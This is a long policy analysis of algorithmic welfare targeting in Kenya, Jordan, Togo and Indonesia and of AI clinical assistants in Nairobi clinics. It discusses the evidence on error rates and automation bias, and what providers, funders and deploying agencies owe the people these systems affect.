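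At least one public warning came a month before the launch, when Lishenga wrote in World Health Expo's *Is proxy means testing ideal for Kenya's healthcare landscape?* (2024) that the formula would wrongly classify poor households as better off. He also pointed out that the national statistics bureau, which would have to keep the data current, was short of money and staff. His prediction about the formula was right, although he had an interest in how the scheme worked because private hospitals depend on its payments.

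### The authority's defence

The authority replied on 6 May 2026, arguing mainly that the old fund had been worse for the poor. In a statement carried by the news site Nairobi Leo, it said an informal worker earning KSh 10,000 a month used to pay KSh 500, or 5%, while someone earning KSh 1 million could pay KSh 1,700, or 0.17%.

This is a serious point, and the worked example partly supports it. Under the old flat fee, the household earning KSh 12,000 would have paid 4.2% of its income and the one earning KSh 72,600 0.7%. Under the formula, they typically pay 4.5% and 1.7%. The new system is less regressive only because the richer household pays more. The poorer one also pays slightly more than before, and it no longer has the legal right to stay out.

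The authority also said that 92% of informal households were assessed at KSh 850 a month or less (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). About 45% were assessed at KSh 300 to KSh 500, and 47% at KSh 501 to KSh 850. These figures don't show whether households were placed in the right band. At 2.75%, a premium of KSh 501 implies an income of about KSh 18,200, so any family in the second band that earns KSh 12,000 is paying too much.

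In the strongest part of its reply, the authority says it groups households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each, to allow for overestimates. The reconstruction may not have captured this step. If the authority uses the bands it reported, the household in the example would pay KSh 501 instead of the KSh 537 implied by the raw formula. That is still about 50% more than the correct KSh 330. The authority could settle the matter by publishing its weights and checking a sample of bills against a new survey.

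The SHA also encouraged anyone with an unfair bill to appeal, and promised quicker reviews. People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026) quotes it as saying that some of the concerns related to "future modelling" and did not affect current premiums. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay while pregnant, had already tried the automated appeal line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason.

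### Who pays, and what has changed

A premium that is too high can keep a family out of the scheme. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living in Nairobi, put off registering until she broke her leg. The formula set her premium at KSh 650 a month, and the hospital required a full year's payment, KSh 7,800, before operating. Her friends raised less than half. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later, but she has not been able to afford the aftercare.

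Most of the scheme's members are not paying. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, reports that the scheme had 16.81 million principal members in March 2026 but only 4.78 million active contributors. About 4.2 million members had formal jobs, where employers deduct the premium. If all of them were active, fewer than 600,000 of the 12.6 million informal members were paying, or about one in twenty. Overcharging can't explain all of this, since some people who could afford the premium may prefer not to pay, and hospitals' complaints about late payment give them a reason. But the formula was designed to bring informal workers into the scheme, and it has clearly not done so yet.

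Deputy President Kithure Kindiki announced a review of the means test after members of parliament complained, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry*. In July 2026 Ruto said he would abandon a separate means test for university funding, and a senator urged him to do the same with the health scheme, as allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reported. The authority was still using its means test in late November. That month Ruto celebrated 33.7 million registrations, a number that includes everyone who signed up but never paid.

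The most useful change may be in how the government finds people too poor to pay anything. The 2023 law envisaged using the means test for this too. But Maritim, Mbau and colleagues (2026) report in *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* that, under recent guidance, the first subsidies will go mainly to families already on welfare registers. They could not tell whether this was a temporary step or a real move away from the formula.

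Kenya's premiums meet all three conditions for a risk shift. The government commissioned a test before the launch but had no current data with which to measure or correct the errors it found, so the system launched before the government could supervise it adequately. The president's office pressed for speed and stood to gain politically. One engineer recalled that the government also asked whether the model could have "a higher yield". The loss fell on households that could not check the formula or easily contest it.

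However, the risk moved mainly within Kenya, from its leaders to its poorer citizens. American money paid for some of the early design advice, but international organisations reportedly advised slowing down. As with Robodebt, officials went ahead despite a warning. That supports the accountability view, but capacity mattered too, because even a willing government would have needed a new national survey to fix the formula.

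### Jordan's Takaful

Jordan's National Aid Fund launched Takaful, a cash programme for poor families, in 2019 with financing from the World Bank. The fund first excludes families that don't meet basic eligibility rules, then uses 57 indicators to rank the rest from poorest to least poor. It pays as many families as its budget allows. Jordan later brought its older monthly benefits into the programme and renamed it the Unified Cash Transfer Programme.

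In *Automated Neglect*, Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the indicators often misrepresent people's circumstances. The formula treats higher electricity and water use as a sign of wealth, but a poor family in a badly insulated home may use more electricity than a richer one with modern appliances. A car also counts against a family, even if they need it to fetch water or get to work and can't afford to fill the tank. The formula did not count non-citizens as part of the household, so the families of Jordanian women married to foreigners, whose husbands and children often lack citizenship, looked smaller and less needy than they were.

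The World Bank defends this kind of targeting as a cost-effective way to spend a limited budget on the poorest. Unlike Kenya's scheme at launch, Jordan's fund checks applications against other government records and visits homes. Rejected families can appeal. But a visiting official can confirm only that a family owns a car, not whether the formula gives the car too much weight. Human Rights Watch wanted the Bank and the government to move towards benefits for everyone in broad groups, such as children or older people. That would leave out far fewer poor families, but it would either cost much more or pay each family less.

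The evidence for a risk shift is weaker in Jordan than in Kenya. The World Bank financed Takaful and has promoted the method in many countries, so a better-placed party pressed for it, and families wrongly turned away bore the loss. But Human Rights Watch relied on interviews, which can show how the formula fails people but not how often. No outsider has rebuilt Jordan's formula as the reporters did Kenya's, and the home visits and record checks are a form of supervision. The first condition is therefore unproved.

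The World Bank paid for a proxy means test in Jordan and reportedly warned against one in Kenya. Those positions may be consistent, because Jordan uses its formula to rank families for a benefit, the purpose Grosh had in mind, while Kenya uses its formula to set the size of a bill.

### Togo's Novissi

When the pandemic closed markets and restricted travel in 2020, Togo's government wanted to send money to people who had lost work. It had no register of poor households and couldn't safely send interviewers door to door. Its emergency programme, Novissi, began by paying informal workers in the capital. It identified them by the occupations listed in the voter register, an approach that didn't work in the countryside, where most people farm.

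The charity GiveDirectly funded the rural expansion, and researchers helped the government choose recipients. They used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons (small local districts). They then surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living conditions and used the answers to train a model to predict poverty from phone records, such as how often people called and how much they spent. The model scored every subscriber in those cantons, and those it rated poorest could claim payments by phone.

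Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, compared the phone model with other methods. It produced 4–21% fewer exclusion errors, the figure the World Bank cites, than the geographic options the government was considering, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. But it produced 9–35% more exclusion errors than methods that require a full register of households, including a proxy means test. These are relative changes, so if paying by area would have missed 500 of every 1,000 poor people, the phone model would have missed between 395 and 480.

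The phone model beat the other methods available to Togo in time. A proxy means test would have been more accurate, but Togo had no register for one, and building it would have taken far longer than the emergency allowed. This is the best evidence in this area for the view that waiting can do more harm than using an imperfect system.

One weakness of the study is that the researchers had helped to design the system they were evaluating. They also trained the phone model on consumption estimates from a proxy means test, because they couldn't measure people's full consumption in a short phone call. The model could not score people without a phone, and in an earlier national survey about 15% of households had none. In a permanent programme, people could also change how they used their phones if they learned that cheap phone habits earned them money.

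Novissi did not clearly shift risk. The researchers measured its errors against several alternatives, which is more supervision than most such systems get. The government also sought the programme to respond to its own emergency. People the model missed went without help they needed, but they did not lose an existing benefit or receive a bill. Maritim and colleagues suggest that similar models could complement other methods in Kenya if officials used them openly.

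### Asking the community instead

The main alternative to a formula is to ask neighbours who is poor. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared the two methods in 640 Indonesian villages. In some, officials chose recipients with a proxy means test. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. In a third group, residents made the ranking and officials then used the formula to check the households near the bottom.

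The formula was slightly more accurate at identifying people with low consumption, misclassifying about 30% of households compared with about 33% for the community meetings. But residents were more satisfied with the results of the meetings. They also seemed to define poverty differently, giving weight to things such as a widow's difficulty in earning a living, which consumption figures can miss. The researchers found no sign that village leaders steered the money to their relatives, but each household received a single payment of only about $3, so leaders had little reason to try. The experiment put almost no one at risk, and it is useful here as a baseline for judging formulas elsewhere.

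Local selection went much worse in Kenya. From 2020 the government tried to give free insurance to a million poor households, and county governments chose most of them. Maritim and colleagues interviewed 23 people involved in the programme, including officials in two counties. One interviewee recalled that the request for names came on 21 December, with 24 hours to reply. Counties sent whatever names they could collect, sometimes under political influence. The programme enrolled 882,291 households, but many of them never learned that they had insurance. The government later spent the money set aside for unregistered households on cover for 200,000 motorcycle-taxi riders.

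Officials at the insurer said these problems were one reason they wanted a "scientific model". The formula removed county politicians' discretion over who counted as poor, and it applies the same rules in every county. But the national government's deadlines left no time to check either the local lists or the formula's results, and both were flawed as a result. Some county officials also said that many of the poorest people have no phone and can't give up a day's work to be assessed. Others expected people to share the answers that produced the lowest premium.

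Maritim and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, so that a formula produces a first list and the community corrects it. In Indonesia the combined method was no more accurate than the meetings alone, so Kenya shouldn't expect a large fall in errors. But community correction would give Kenya a way to catch cases like that of the farmer in Murang'a. His neighbours presumably know that he skips meals, so even if nobody at a village meeting could calculate 2.75% of his income, they could recognise that he is poor.

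## What chatbots and clinical assistants in thinly staffed services show

Clinicians can ignore bad advice from a generative AI assistant. Welfare formulas lack this safeguard, so a Kenyan family whose health premium is too high has to pay it or appeal. The best evidence on how well the safeguard works comes from private clinics in Nairobi, where an assistant improved clinicians' written decisions but had no clear effect on patients' health. Those clinics monitored the tool closely and coached their staff, which many government clinics could not afford to do.

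### Advising and deciding

Wrong advice does harm only if the clinician fails to catch it, and catching it takes time to read the advice and enough knowledge to spot the error. Suppose a nurse sees 100 patients in an eight-hour day. She has less than five minutes for each, compared with about 11 at the Nairobi clinics. If she accepts whatever the assistant suggests because checking takes too long, the assistant is in effect making the decisions. If she dismisses every warning, she avoids being misled but gets no benefit from the assistant.

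Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* linked ignored warnings to time pressure and too much information. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. Clinicians may have too much to take in, or they may stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. More staff could help with the overload, but better-chosen warnings are needed to keep clinicians from tuning out repeated ones.

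Patients usually don't see the advice an AI gives their clinician, so they depend on the clinician to catch mistakes. A pupil sees an AI tutor's answers, but she is using the tutor because she doesn't know the subject, so she may miss its mistakes.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year's internship, see most patients. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It reads an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal but doesn't have to act on it.

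*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which officers had it, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
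|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Officers had received some training by then, but they left red warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20%. Penda had also made the software faster, which may explain part of the drop.

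Treatment errors were still common with the tool. The published figures imply that the doctors found them in about 49% of visits with it, compared with about 57% without it. These ratings are rough, because two doctors judging the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Officers with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was.

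Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. In a follow-up call about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Most patients did not answer the call.

OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse and report it. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. OpenAI also selected the doctors who rated the notes, but these doctors did not know which group each note came from, which limited the scope for bias.

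### The 2026 trial

In a second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in summer 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when officers used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed urgent care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

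Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups attended different mixes of clinics, and after adjusting for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the range of plausible results ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial can't show that the tool helped, though it does make a large benefit unlikely.

Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in their notes, according to six Kenyan family doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits. The tool did not clearly change how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

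Better decisions may have had little effect on the main result because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. The trial could reliably detect a drop in failures only if they fell by at least half, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Some officers in the comparison group had probably learned from an earlier version of the tool, which Penda introduced in 2024. That would narrow the difference between the groups.

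The funding was more independent this time and came from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, though it had given Penda credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### When clinicians reject good advice and accept bad advice

The trial's doctors also examined 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed 20% fully and ignored 23%. The doctors thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases, so most of the problems arose because officers did not fully act on good advice.

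*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 Penda records from July to September 2024, before the current version of AI Consult. The tool had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. But in 118 cases, an officer's first notes contained a risk that was gone from the final version.

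At those rates, the nurse with 100 patients would get about eight harmful recommendations a day, and about five would end up in her notes. If she had no time to check, all eight might end up there. The tool did more good than harm as long as adding one harmful recommendation to the notes was less than about 1.8 times as bad as removing one risk was good.

Training does not reliably protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 experiment in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average,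 compared with 84.9% for the others.

About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors had more than 12 minutes for each case, well over twice as long as the nurse has for each patient. The suggestions contained errors much more often than a good model's would, so the experiment shows how doctors respond to bad advice rather than how often they get it.

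Two cases at Penda show what can depend on a clinician's response to the tool. An officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist later confirmed the defect. During the first month of the 2025 study, however, another infant died after the tool issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the officer saw them, because the software did not yet display red warnings reliably.

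### Why Penda is an unusual test

Penda had the supervision that the hypothetical ministry of social affairs lacks. Its staff tried to make the tool fail before launch, and could then review more than 8,000 of its responses a day. They also watched officers at work in every clinic, and so discovered that the software often responded too slowly to be useful. By the test used for welfare systems, AI Consult therefore did not shift risk, even though OpenAI gained a favourable study from it.

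Even Penda's own checks may have missed problems. In an early audit of 100 randomly chosen cases, its quality team found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, as the later review found, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been about 3 in 10,000. The two teams probably had different standards of harm, or the tool changed between the checks. A ministry that relied only on a supplier's audit would not know which standard the supplier had used.

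Government oversight was limited. Kenya's health ministry and its Digital Health Agency approved the first study, but before the 2026 trial the country's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. If it takes the same view of similar tools, a public clinic could adopt one without that regulator testing it.

Staffing also differs. Penda has more than 100 clinical officers for just over 1,000 visits a day, so even if only half are on duty, each sees about 20 patients. Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 patients, according to George. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards of care might benefit more from the tool, because Penda's standards were already relatively high. This is plausible, but clinics that make more mistakes also tend to have fewer staff to act on the tool's warnings.

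### AI tutors and teachers

The most encouraging result in schools comes from a six-week after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria, where public secondary school pupils used an AI tutor with guidance from teachers. Ya Libnan's *Six weeks, remarkable progress* (2026) reports that World Bank researchers estimated the pupils' gains as equivalent to one and a half to two years of ordinary learning.

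The comparison group had only its usual schooling, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra lessons and the teachers' attention. It also provides little evidence of what would happen if a government took the cheaper option of giving pupils the chatbot without the teachers.

Before buying Letrus, an AI tool that gives feedback on essays, Brazil let economists choose at random which of 178 public schools would get it. Vota (2026), in *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?*, asks whether the Gates Foundation will be as careful. In September 2026 the foundation promised at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reports that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said AI could not make up for the billions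 that governments had cut from global health.

### Horizon1000

Through Horizon1000, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation aim to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, which will take assistants into much more typical health services. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that the partners call the programme a "pilot", but it would cover more than 60 times as many clinics as Penda runs. It is due to expand from Rwanda to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026).

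It is unclear how far Horizon1000 has progressed. When Bill Gates visited Rwanda in July 2026, a Rwandan newspaper's list of his foundation's projects still described Horizon1000 by its budget and aims (*What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?*, carried by allAfrica, 2026). During the visit, Gates argued that Africa should get AI early because waiting for richer countries to benefit first would widen the gap in health (*Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap*, allAfrica, 2026).

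The partners say they will judge progress by whether the tools improve patient care and health workers' daily work, according to Xtalks, a trade publication. That is a better standard than the number of clinics reached, but the Penda trial shows how hard such improvements are to measure. Horizon1000 is large enough to measure them. If the partners introduced the tools in random order, as Andhra Pradesh did with its smartcards, following 100 patients at each clinic would give them a sample of 100,000.

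### Anthropic's agreements with Rwanda and Kenya

Anthropic has agreed to supply Rwanda's government developers with Claude, training and credits, under an agreement that covers health, education and the public sector. George notes that the public announcement does not explain how the agreement treats data. If a Rwandan agency uses Claude to build a service for patients, the agency will presumably be the deployer and have to answer for any mistakes.

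Anthropic also works with Rwanda and ALX, a technology training company, to bring AI into teaching. The three partners reported their first-year results in late November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). They were reporting on their own programme, so an outside evaluation would be a useful check. Figures on how many teachers took part or liked the tools would show demand. To find out whether pupils learned more, researchers would need to compare their test results with those of similar classes without the tools.

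Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in September 2026. According to Nyambura's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*, it covers skills, research, safety and public-sector uses of AI. A framework for cooperation like this is harder to evaluate than Rwanda's agreement, where one can at least check whether developers received their credits and training.

Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) notes that the signing came days after Anthropic named Kenya in a report on malicious uses of Claude. The timing doesn't show that one led to the other. The report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and other abuses that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its African case studies also include Sudan and Mali, according to the Institute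 for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026).

The report shows that a provider can detect some problems that a government might miss. But Anthropic was looking for people who use Claude to do harm. A nurse who follows bad advice in good faith would not stand out in such a search, so somebody in the health service would have to look for her mistakes.

### After the launch and after the credits

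The published studies measured the quality of advice, how often clinicians followed it and what happened to patients over two weeks. They give little idea of how a public health service would monitor an assistant over years, as the model changes. By the time the 2026 trial came out, OpenAI already had much newer models than GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to do better, but a clinic that switches models still needs to check that the new one recommends drugs the clinic stocks.

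The end of free credits may matter less for these tools than for larger services. In the trial, running the model cost about four cents per patient. At that price, using it for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would cost about $16,000. Horizon1000's budget averages $50,000 per clinic, which would cover the model for 1.25 million consultations. The model should therefore account for only a small part of the project's costs. The trial's estimate left out other costs, such as computers, electronic records and the staff who run them.

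A health ministry that loses its outside funding might therefore keep the assistant and cut the coaches. The Penda figures suggest how much less the assistant might then reduce treatment errors, which fell by only 4% before coaching began and by 13% afterwards. Officers who have already learned to use the tool might keep some of the improvement, but new staff would start without it.

Losing the assistant altogether could be worse. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on such tools for a long time may lose some of their own skill. But over eleven weeks in the 2025 study, officers with the tool made fewer mistakes even before it warned them. Neither study tested how officers who had grown used to the tool managed without it.

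## What providers, funders and deployers owe a buyer that cannot supervise

The hypothetical ministry of social affairs can't test its scoring system. The software company, the foundation and the contractor probably could, but it doesn't follow that they must. The company could argue that it delivered what it had agreed to, and that a government is responsible for its own welfare decisions.

An outsider might owe more than its contract requires for at least four reasons. It may have contributed to the harm, profited from the system, or been best able to prevent the harm, or the buyer may have been especially vulnerable to its choices.

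### Four grounds for a duty

Contribution is the most familiar ground. The contractor that loaded a nine-year-old register and switched the system on helped cause the widow's loss. A contribution has to be substantial, and the harm foreseeable. Otherwise the ministry's electricity supplier would also be to blame, because it too made the rejection possible. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) uses a similar test, under which a company contributes if it facilitates or encourages harm by someone else and its part is more than minor.

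Profit is a better guide to who should pay for repairs than to who should have prevented the harm. It matters because it seems unfair for one party to keep the gains from a system while others bear the losses. But when the invented ministry changed its method, 170 households gained a benefit and 120 lost one, and the 170 owe the widow nothing. A charity can also be careless about a launch from which it gains nothing.

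Lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose checking the formula against 500 households would cost the software company $30,000, because it already employs statisticians, and the ministry $90,000, because it would have to hire them. If the check would save families $200,000 in wrongly withheld benefits, the company should do it. The ministry or the foundation could still pay, so this principle is a better guide to who should do the check than to who should pay for it. An awkward side effect is that a company that studies how its product performs takes on more duties than one that doesn't.

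The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we owe special duties to many people to whom we have promised nothing. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on his book, he traced all such duties to a responsibility to protect other people's interests to the extent that they depend on our choices or are specially vulnerable to them. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* discusses the rival view that special duties come from agreements, such as promises.

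Goodin's account fits professional relationships well. A doctor must avoid harming her patients and also act for their good, and according to *Professional Responsibilities*, Goodin derived both duties from the client's vulnerability. A ministry that can't check a formula depends on its supplier in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because patients expect a doctor to put their interests first, while buyers know that a salesman works for his company. But knowing this doesn't help a ministry that has no way to find out whether the product works except through the supplier.

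The ministry depends on the company and families depend on the ministry, so both are vulnerable, but their interests can conflict. A police force that can't test its face recognition is vulnerable to its supplier, but if it wants to identify protesters, helping it do so accurately would make the protesters worse off. The duty is therefore mainly to the people the system affects, and the ministry's weakness matters because it leaves them without protection.

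### A company that sold through a reseller

Suppose a company sells a general scoring tool to a regional reseller for $20,000. The reseller adapts the tool and sells it to the ministry for $200,000, telling the company only that the client is in the public sector. The four grounds now lead to different conclusions.

The OECD uses two examples of employee-monitoring software to show when a seller contributes to harm. In the first, a company sells the software to an employer with a record of unlawful union busting, which uses it to pick out workers to dismiss. The seller contributed to the harm because the design lacked safeguards and the customer's record made abuse likely. In the second, a university obtains the software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff. The seller did not contribute, because the stated use was unlikely to do harm and nothing marked the customer as high-risk.

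By that reasoning, the maker of the scoring tool might have contributed little. But the OECD also suggests that companies flag high-risk sales, train their sales partners and give them a way to report risks. Not knowing how a client would use the tool is a weak excuse if the company never asked.

If responsibility depends on profit, the reseller owes the most, because it took in $180,000 more than it paid for the tool. The party best able to prevent the harm changes over time. Before the launch, the reseller could most easily have discovered the old register. Once complaints arrive, the company may be the only party that can change the software. On Goodin's view, the widow depends on the company's choices even though neither has heard of the other. But the company can't protect her until it finds out who is using its product.

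The most defensible position is that a company's duty grows with what it knows about how its tool is used. At the sale, it should ask about the intended use and state the tool's limits. If it learns that a ministry is using the tool to award benefits, it should test the tool, warn the ministry or, if those steps fail, suspend access. The OECD takes a similar approach, under which a company linked to harm only through a business partner can become a contributor if it carries on without trying to reduce the harm.

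When several parties are involved, each can also claim that another is responsible. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), gives the example of Spain's national football league, which a regulator fined over an alleged failure to assess the risks of biometric checks in stadiums. The league replied that it wasn't responsible for processing the data. Goodin's later work proposes assigning responsibilities to particular people, and Murakami (2025), in *ロバート・グッディンの功利主義的責任論*, connects this idea to vulnerability. For the ministry, this would mean a contract that names who tests the system, who issues warnings and who can stop it.

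### What each party owes

A provider should disclose a system's limits in terms the buyer can use. The developers of the Latin American child-welfare model reported the area under its ROC curve, but a ministry with two data staff would learn more from being told that the model misses 27 of every 100 children who are later separated from their families. The OECD recommends documenting a model's deficiencies and biases and adapting company disclosures to their audience.

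International bodies disagree about how far disclosure should go. The UN Working Group wants transparency about algorithms to take priority over trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high. The OECD says companies need not reveal their code or datasets unless the law requires it. For most buyers, error rates are more useful than code, and a company can publish them without revealing how its product works.

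Providers also owe a test on local data, because a formula that works in one country may fail in another where poor families own different things. The test can be small. If the company and the ministry visit a random sample of 500 eligible households and find that the system would reject 30% of them, the true rate is probably between 26% and 34%. That wouldn't reveal every fault, but the minister would know before the launch roughly what share of eligible families the system turns away.

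Some uses are unsuitable however much the buyer knows. A provider whose proxy means test is designed to rank families should decline to sell it for setting bills and should offer an alternative. The OECD's list of options for companies includes prohibiting certain uses and turning away certain customers.

A funder should pay for supervision as well as the launch. Suppose the foundation has $400,000, enough for two years of software fees. It could instead pay for one year of fees and 50,000 home visits at $4 each. If the register lists 100,000 households, the visits would bring half of it up to date. The foundation would have a less impressive project to report, but the system would reject fewer people like the widow.

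Funders can also obtain information that families can't. Jordan's National Aid Fund refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of its formula's indicators and their weights, saying they were for internal use and "constantly changing". Human Rights Watch wants the World Bank to publish audits of every programme it finances that uses algorithmic decisions, including the rate of exclusion errors, the reasons for them and any corrections. A lender could require this information as a condition of the loan.

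A contractor is often the first to see that something is wrong, but its warning must reach someone who can stop the system in time. The Dutch legal adviser's memo took three years to reach parliament in full, and IDinsight's final report on Kenya's formula arrived only days before the launch. The contractor's usual contact may be a project manager who would be blamed for any delay. The OECD suggests agreeing on a response plan before launch that defines which problems require action, who decides, and whether the plan is binding. A weak ministry's contract could also require the contractor to copy serious warnings to the funder and the national auditor, and to pause new rejections if nobody replies within five days. This requirement would help because a contractor that hopes for more work from the ministry has a reason to keep quiet.

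The deploying agency owes citizens reasons for its decisions and a way to appeal them. As the UN Working Group points out, people can't usually opt out of a public service as they might stop using a business. If the ministry tells the widow only that she scored 61, she has nothing to dispute, but if it tells her that the register still lists her husband's wages, she can bring his death certificate. Appeals must go to someone who can change the decision. The Working Group suggests moving the burden of proof to businesses and public authorities, so the ministry would have to show that its record was right.

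The agency doesn't need data scientists for this. The hypothetical ministry couldn't audit its formula, but it could let district clerks restore a payment for a month while someone checked the facts.

### What existing rules require

Several sets of international rules already include parts of these duties, but they cover different parties, and few give a wrongly rejected family anywhere to complain.

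| Rules | Whom they cover | Force | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | All states and companies | Not a treaty | The principles have no complaints body of their own |
| OECD guidance on AI | Multinational companies, including investors | Voluntary | Affected people and groups, to a National Contact Point |
| World Bank Environmental and Social Framework | The Bank and governments that borrow for projects | The Bank's own policy, applied to borrowers through loan agreements | People harmed by a project the Bank finances, to its Inspection Panel |
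| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of systems sold or used in the EU | Law, with fines | Mainly people affected in the EU, to national authorities |

The UN principles have the widest reach. Under them, states should protect people from abuse by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to remedies. The Working Group applies the principles to governments that buy and deploy AI. It found that public buyers know less about AI than vendors do and have little time to question what vendors tell them. But the principles depend on national courts and regulators for enforcement, and these are often weakest in the countries where people most need them.

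The OECD guidance is much more specific about what companies should do. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* dates its release to 19 February 2026. Governments that follow the OECD's wider guidelines for multinationals run National Contact Points, which handle complaints. These offices can mediate and publish their conclusions, but they can't order compensation. The Accountability Toolkit's *NCP Complaint Pathfinder* warns that complaints can't be anonymous, although complainants can ask for confidentiality. The widow might be able to complain about the software company this way, but not about the ministry. China has not adopted the guidelines, so they offer little protection when a Chinese company sells face recognition to another country that hasn't adopted them either. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a response from the campaign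 network OECD Watch, calls the guidance useful but its omission of many of AI's risks regrettable.

The World Bank's framework, adopted in 2016, has more force because funding depends on it. It requires the Bank to guard against discrimination and give particular consideration to disadvantaged groups. These requirements could apply to a welfare formula as well as to a dam. The Bank already treats some digital projects as high-risk. *Ethiopia Digital ID for Inclusion and Services Project*, an entry in the Early Warning System's database of development projects, lists a risk rating of A for the digital ID.

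People harmed by such a project can complain to the World Bank Inspection Panel. According to the Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)*, it examines whether the Bank followed its own policies, acts only on a written request, and is not a court. It doesn't judge the borrowing government, so it can't order a ministry to restore anyone's benefit.

A case from Ecuador suggests how a funder might escape responsibility for AI. The Bank lent $80 million for a census, and community groups complained that it had undercounted indigenous people and other minorities, whose areas could lose public money. In January 2025 the Panel recommended against an investigation, partly because the government does not base its policies on the census alone. The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the Inspection Panel's Recommendation to Not Investigate* objects that the Bank could now avoid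 blame whenever a government makes a decision between the project and the harm. The Center helped to bring the complaint, so it is not neutral, but the worry is reasonable. A funder could use the same defence for a clinical assistant, because the assistant only advises and a nurse always makes the decision. The defence would be weaker for Jordan's formula, because its ranking largely determines who gets paid.

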